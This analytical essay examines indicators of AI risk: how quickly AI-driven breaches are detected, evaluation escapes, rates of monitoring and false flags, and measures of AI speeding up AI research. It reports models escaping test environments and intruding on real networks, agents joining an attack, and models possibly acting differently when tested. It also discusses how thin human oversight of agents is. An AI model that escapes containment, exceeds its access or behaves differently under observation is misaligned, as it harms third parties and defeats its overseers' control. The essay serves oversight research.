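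Four incidents are too few for an average, and they probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found and made public. It omits breaches that nobody ever notices, as well as recent ones that haven't surfaced yet. A similar breach in September 2026 that took as long to surface as Google's could easily remain unknown until the new year.

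These lags measure how long people took to notice an event, which can be much longer than it took them to notice the capability behind it. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks on its own. Anthropic's breaches began that month, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July.

### A new capability or a faulty test

An incident can reflect a more capable model or only a badly configured test. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had reached three real organisations through misconfigured evaluations. Whether or not the models' reasoning treated this access as authorised, a sound test would have kept real targets out of reach. The breaches are therefore strong evidence of poor containment. They are only weak evidence of a capability shift, because AISI had already measured similar abilities in a related model.

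To tell whether an escape was due to a faulty set-up alone or also to a change in capability, a tester can put an older model in the same set-up. If the older model also gets out, the fault explains the incident. If only the newer one does, capability has probably changed too.

Zero Energy is close to such an experiment. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error in the network's set-up let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. But because of the error, the result is good evidence only that the Astra models can take over such a network from the inside, not that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

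The Hugging Face incident looks more like a new capability. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and intruded on another company's working network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and has a reason to make the threat sound dramatic, but by this account the model broke out by itself rather than using access someone had left open. It is still hard to say how recent the capability was without testing an older model in the same environment.

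### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring can catch behaviour too rare to appear in a test. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 500 tasks has a 5% chance of catching it. Over 54,000 tasks, the behaviour would occur about five times on average, and the chance of at least one case is more than 99%. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation of about that size, based on its staff's coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

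If the monitoring software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, 54,000 tasks would produce about 540 false flags along with the five real cases. Investigators would have to check more than 100 flags for each real case, which may be one reason developers find incidents late.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Records of real use avoid this problem, and they can also show how large numbers of agents act together. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, which nobody could have learned by testing one agent at a time.

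Monitoring can also reveal what people do with a model. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. No pre-release test could have shown who would attempt this or against whom. But a developer can monitor only the systems it runs. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy that the company can't monitor. Haigh expects such open models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027.

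After that, much of the evidence will have to come from victims. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI. A planned British law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a similar rule had applied to the developer in the Medicare case, the 24 hours would have started only when the developer found out, so the Australian government would have heard 45 to 75 days after the event instead of 84.

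## Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

Test schedules and reporting deadlines assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its present pace. That assumption would be wrong if AI systems took over much of the work of building better ones. Good evidence of Anthropic's faster pace became public about 13 months after it began. If the pace doubled, then after a lag that long the public would be unaware of as much progress as 26 months would have produced at the old pace.

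Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. A short essay, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, adds that this acceleration might bring dangerous capabilities sooner while safety research and defences fail to keep up, and that people might not understand events quickly enough to respond.

The worry is about a feedback loop. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to bring a further $k$ units. If $k$ is below 1, the first unit eventually leads to

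$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

units in total. That is 1.4 units when $k$ is 0.3, five when it is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress would speed up until something else ran short. An error in estimating $k$ hardly matters while $k$ is small, but it matters enormously when $k$ is close to 1, so it would help to know early whether $k$ is rising.

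### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's policy concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of any speedup caused by AI doing the research. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the April 2026 wording, which sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

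Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and better methods make that power three times as effective, so models improve as if they had nine times the computing power. Two years of such progress amount to an 81-fold increase. If computing power still only tripled in the year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. Research on methods would therefore have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace.

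In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained why it doesn't use the overall pace of model improvement alone to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, so the cause of a faster pace still has to be found. But Anthropic considers the overall pace a good way to rule the effect out, because if models aren't improving faster, AI is probably not speeding up their development.

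The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 because they had used up the easy ideas, and AI added the other five. The index would still rise 15 points a year, even though AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast.

Anterola and colleagues question whether the cause of faster AI progress should matter. Faster progress gives everyone less time to prepare for cyberattacks or lost jobs, whatever the cause, which is a good reason to act on the overall pace. The cause matters more for predicting future progress, because a company can't triple its staff every year, but AI may speed up research more with each new model.

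### How Anthropic explained the gains in Mythos

Anthropic's index had bent upwards by the time the company announced Mythos. Anthropic concluded that human researchers were responsible for the change. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time.

Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least share with the public, because the details would help competitors. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers have to rely on Anthropic's account.

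The interviews also don't rule out that AI helped indirectly. A researcher can truthfully say that an idea was hers, even if AI wrote the code that let her test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test three. Without AI, she would probably still have found the good idea, but later. To estimate AI's contribution, Anthropic would need to know how much later. Researchers may not be able to judge this, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had saved them time even on tasks they had just finished.

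Anthropic's other direct argument is that the bend reflects the work that went into Mythos, which people did with earlier models. Staff began using Mythos itself on 24 February 2026, so any effect it had on research could appear only in later models. This is correct, but it means the index can never rule out that the newest model is speeding up research, because no one can measure that effect until the model's successors exist.

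### What the laboratories count

AI companies publish several figures on how much of their own work AI does. The table gives the main ones.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Whether the code is useful |
| Anthropic's merged code per contributor | 1 (2021–2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) | Length and value of the code |
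| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | How much faster the research goes |
| OpenAI agents' success on four- to eight-hour research tasks | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (autumn 2026) | How much help people gave |

The first figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, can't rise much further, so it is becoming as uninformative as a saturated benchmark. By August the company was describing Claude's share only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The amount of code has no such ceiling. Engineers were saving about five times as many sets of changes as six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, though the researchers behind that figure warned that more code isn't necessarily better.

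Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to cover research as a whole. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

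To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The second copy may catch mistakes by the first, but the two probably share blind spots. If Claude tends to mistake close direction for light supervision, the index will be too high, and people would have to rate a sample of the same tasks to find out by how much.

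The jump from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates the change in capability, because the index counts only tasks that crossed a single threshold. If how far AI can take a task follows a bell curve across tasks, going from 1% to 26% above the threshold requires a shift of 1.7 standard deviations. A second shift of the same size would raise the share to 85%, and a third to almost 100%. Equal improvements in AI would therefore raise the index by 25 points, then 59, then 15, so a very rapid rise in the next few months would not by itself show that AI was improving faster.

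In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the word "direct". OpenAI's agents succeeded in only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successes. These figures suggest that agents finished fewer than one in five such tasks alone. An intern who needed this much help could still be useful, especially one who works at night and costs little, but the title "intern" doesn't indicate how much the agents speed up OpenAI's research.

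### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who introduced the time horizon, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate researcher uplift. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI in effect speeds up all of a researcher's work (the $L$ in Redwood's formula).

His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

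$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, the uplift is $M^{\beta}$. For example, if $M$ is 8 and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

The model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 1 in this model. $\sigma$ would be 0 if extra code were worthless without more of everything else, and very large if code could fully replace other work. Kwa calculated what an eightfold increase implies for other values of $\sigma$, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

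| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will code less and spend more time on the rest, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to reach eight times the output. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to reach the same output. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

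Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person has, and that others at METR disagree with him. The result depends much more on $\beta$ than on $\sigma$. He set $\beta$ at 50% because that was about the middle of what the people he asked found reasonable. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the simple model would give an uplift of exactly 2, and at 30% it would give 1.9.

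The eightfold figure is also uncertain, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers with comparable tasks wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which implies an uplift of 2.1 in the simple model. Kwa doubts the correction should be much larger. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, so he thinks wordiness explains little of the later rise to eight times.

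But some of that later rise could be code that hardly matters. METR staff, for example, have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis to check one number. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Anthropic would then have roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood's guess of 1.55. Rush agrees that a single researcher could plausibly be twice as productive, but he thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one measure.

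Evidence from outside Anthropic supports Rush's doubts about value. Demirer and colleagues used an elasticity of 0.25 to explain why GitHub developers wrote much more code but released little more software. With that elasticity, Kwa's equations would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast while researchers spent 1.5% of their time on it. That is implausible, so either research at Anthropic differs greatly from ordinary software work, or people with AI write more code than is worth writing, which would violate Kwa's assumption about how they use their time.

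Kwa's central estimate, which counts only coding help, is an uplift of about 2.5. AI probably helps with other work as well, which would raise the figure. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, and this evidence doesn't support a much narrower range.

### Has research accelerated twofold?

Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled the pace of its research is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because researchers also need computing power. Using Redwood's exponent of 0.55, he calculates that an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Redwood's full formula gives 1.5 times for the same uplift. The pace would double at an uplift of about 3.5 by Kwa's method and 5.3 by Redwood's formula.

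OpenAI's records are also evidence that its research system does not run itself. If OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, as Ramez Naam calculated, people still have to check nearly everything the agents do.

The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating research is METR's study inside Anthropic, which put the company's pace at 1.9 times its level before October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR did not think growth in computing power explained the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to AI's role in research, though METR was very unsure of that share.

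These estimates allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's threshold. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress $1.9/1.18 = 1.6$ times as fast, which is below the threshold. If the true acceleration were 3, the top of METR's range, the same calculation would give 2.1, which is above it. The result reaches the threshold when the total acceleration is about 2.7.

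The comparison may be too favourable to Anthropic, because staff were already using AI in 2025 and the old pace included some of that help. The threshold also covers a doubling that the company *expects*. If AI-attributable acceleration is 1.6 and rising, a reasonable person could expect it to reach 2 before long. That makes it easier to see why Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

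METR's finding doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic reported in April. Human researchers may have produced the gains that led to Mythos, and AI most of the later ones. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check METR's 80% either. The company's staff had also tripled in a year, so the remaining 20% has to account for that growth along with everything else.

### Why so much automation can change the pace so little

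In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, but the pace of progress changed much less. One reason is that people have become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the slowest step once Claude was writing most of the code. Anthropic recognised this as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

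A later study at the company, covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents spend about 80% of a session waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. In a ten-hour session, the agent works for two hours, so doubling its speed would save one hour. Setting up and supervising AI also grew from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. The waiting matters little if one person runs many agents, but it shows that human attention is scarcer than AI labour.

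Oversight takes some of the same attention. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. The company could remove this bottleneck by letting agents decide more for themselves, but then it would know less about what they were doing.

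Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year. With Redwood's exponents, that would make research about 1.6 times as productive each year, even without help from AI. Yet the public frontier on Epoch AI's index has advanced at about the same 14 points a year since September 2024. One explanation is that the extra effort only offset the rising difficulty. If so, AI could be doing a great deal of research without making the trend steeper.

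Kwa finds this less reassuring than it sounds. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the resources going into research would be five times as productive. AI would account for only a factor of two, which would barely meet Anthropic's threshold. Rising difficulty would offset some of the fivefold gain, but nobody knows how much.

The final reason is the delay while a company trains a model, gives it to staff, and waits for them to build the next one with it. Claude took on most of its leading role between February and August 2026, so much of the effect would appear only in models that Anthropic finished from the summer onwards. METR's estimate rose when it included Anthropic's unreleased models, as one would expect if the effect is growing, although three models is a small sample.

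### Indicators that outsiders could check

Sarma and colleagues think laboratories should track how much AI speeds up their own research, because outside guesses would be far less reliable. They also understand why a company might not want to publish the results when its competitors don't. Anthropic has said that other developers could produce the same kinds of figures and have third parties validate them (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

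Outsiders can already look for some signs that AI is speeding up AI research by comparing new models with a fixed earlier trend on a public index. Anterola and colleagues suggest also checking whether scores on AI research tasks have sped up, and whether computing power for training and experiments jumped at the same time. If capability breaks from its trend and computing power does not, AI becomes a more likely cause.

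Hiring is weaker evidence. NDTV reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical staff. The drop could mean that AI has taken over beginners' work, but a fast-growing company may also prefer people who need no training.

A longer paper, also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposes tracking how much of a company's research budget goes to capital rather than people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the research. The budget figure would be fairly easy to audit. Listed companies have to publish accounts, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, but published accounts may not separate computing for research from computing for customers.

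Time records would be especially useful for testing Kwa's estimate, because he had to assume how much time researchers used to spend coding and how well code substitutes for other work. His model implies that each hour is 23 times as productive if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, but less than five times as productive if they spend 83%. Two-week diaries from a few dozen researchers would rule out many of the values in his table.

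Outside evaluators could collect such records if they worked inside the companies. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could rate a few hundred tasks from the automation index without seeing Claude's ratings, then rate the same kinds of task again six months later.

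A company could also test directly whether AI is speeding up its research, without asking researchers whether it helped. When a new model is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its research teams at once and to the rest six weeks later. If the first group tested more ideas and found more that improved the next model, AI would be the likely reason. Six weeks is too short to measure the whole effect on progress, and teams that share code would make the difference between the groups harder to detect.
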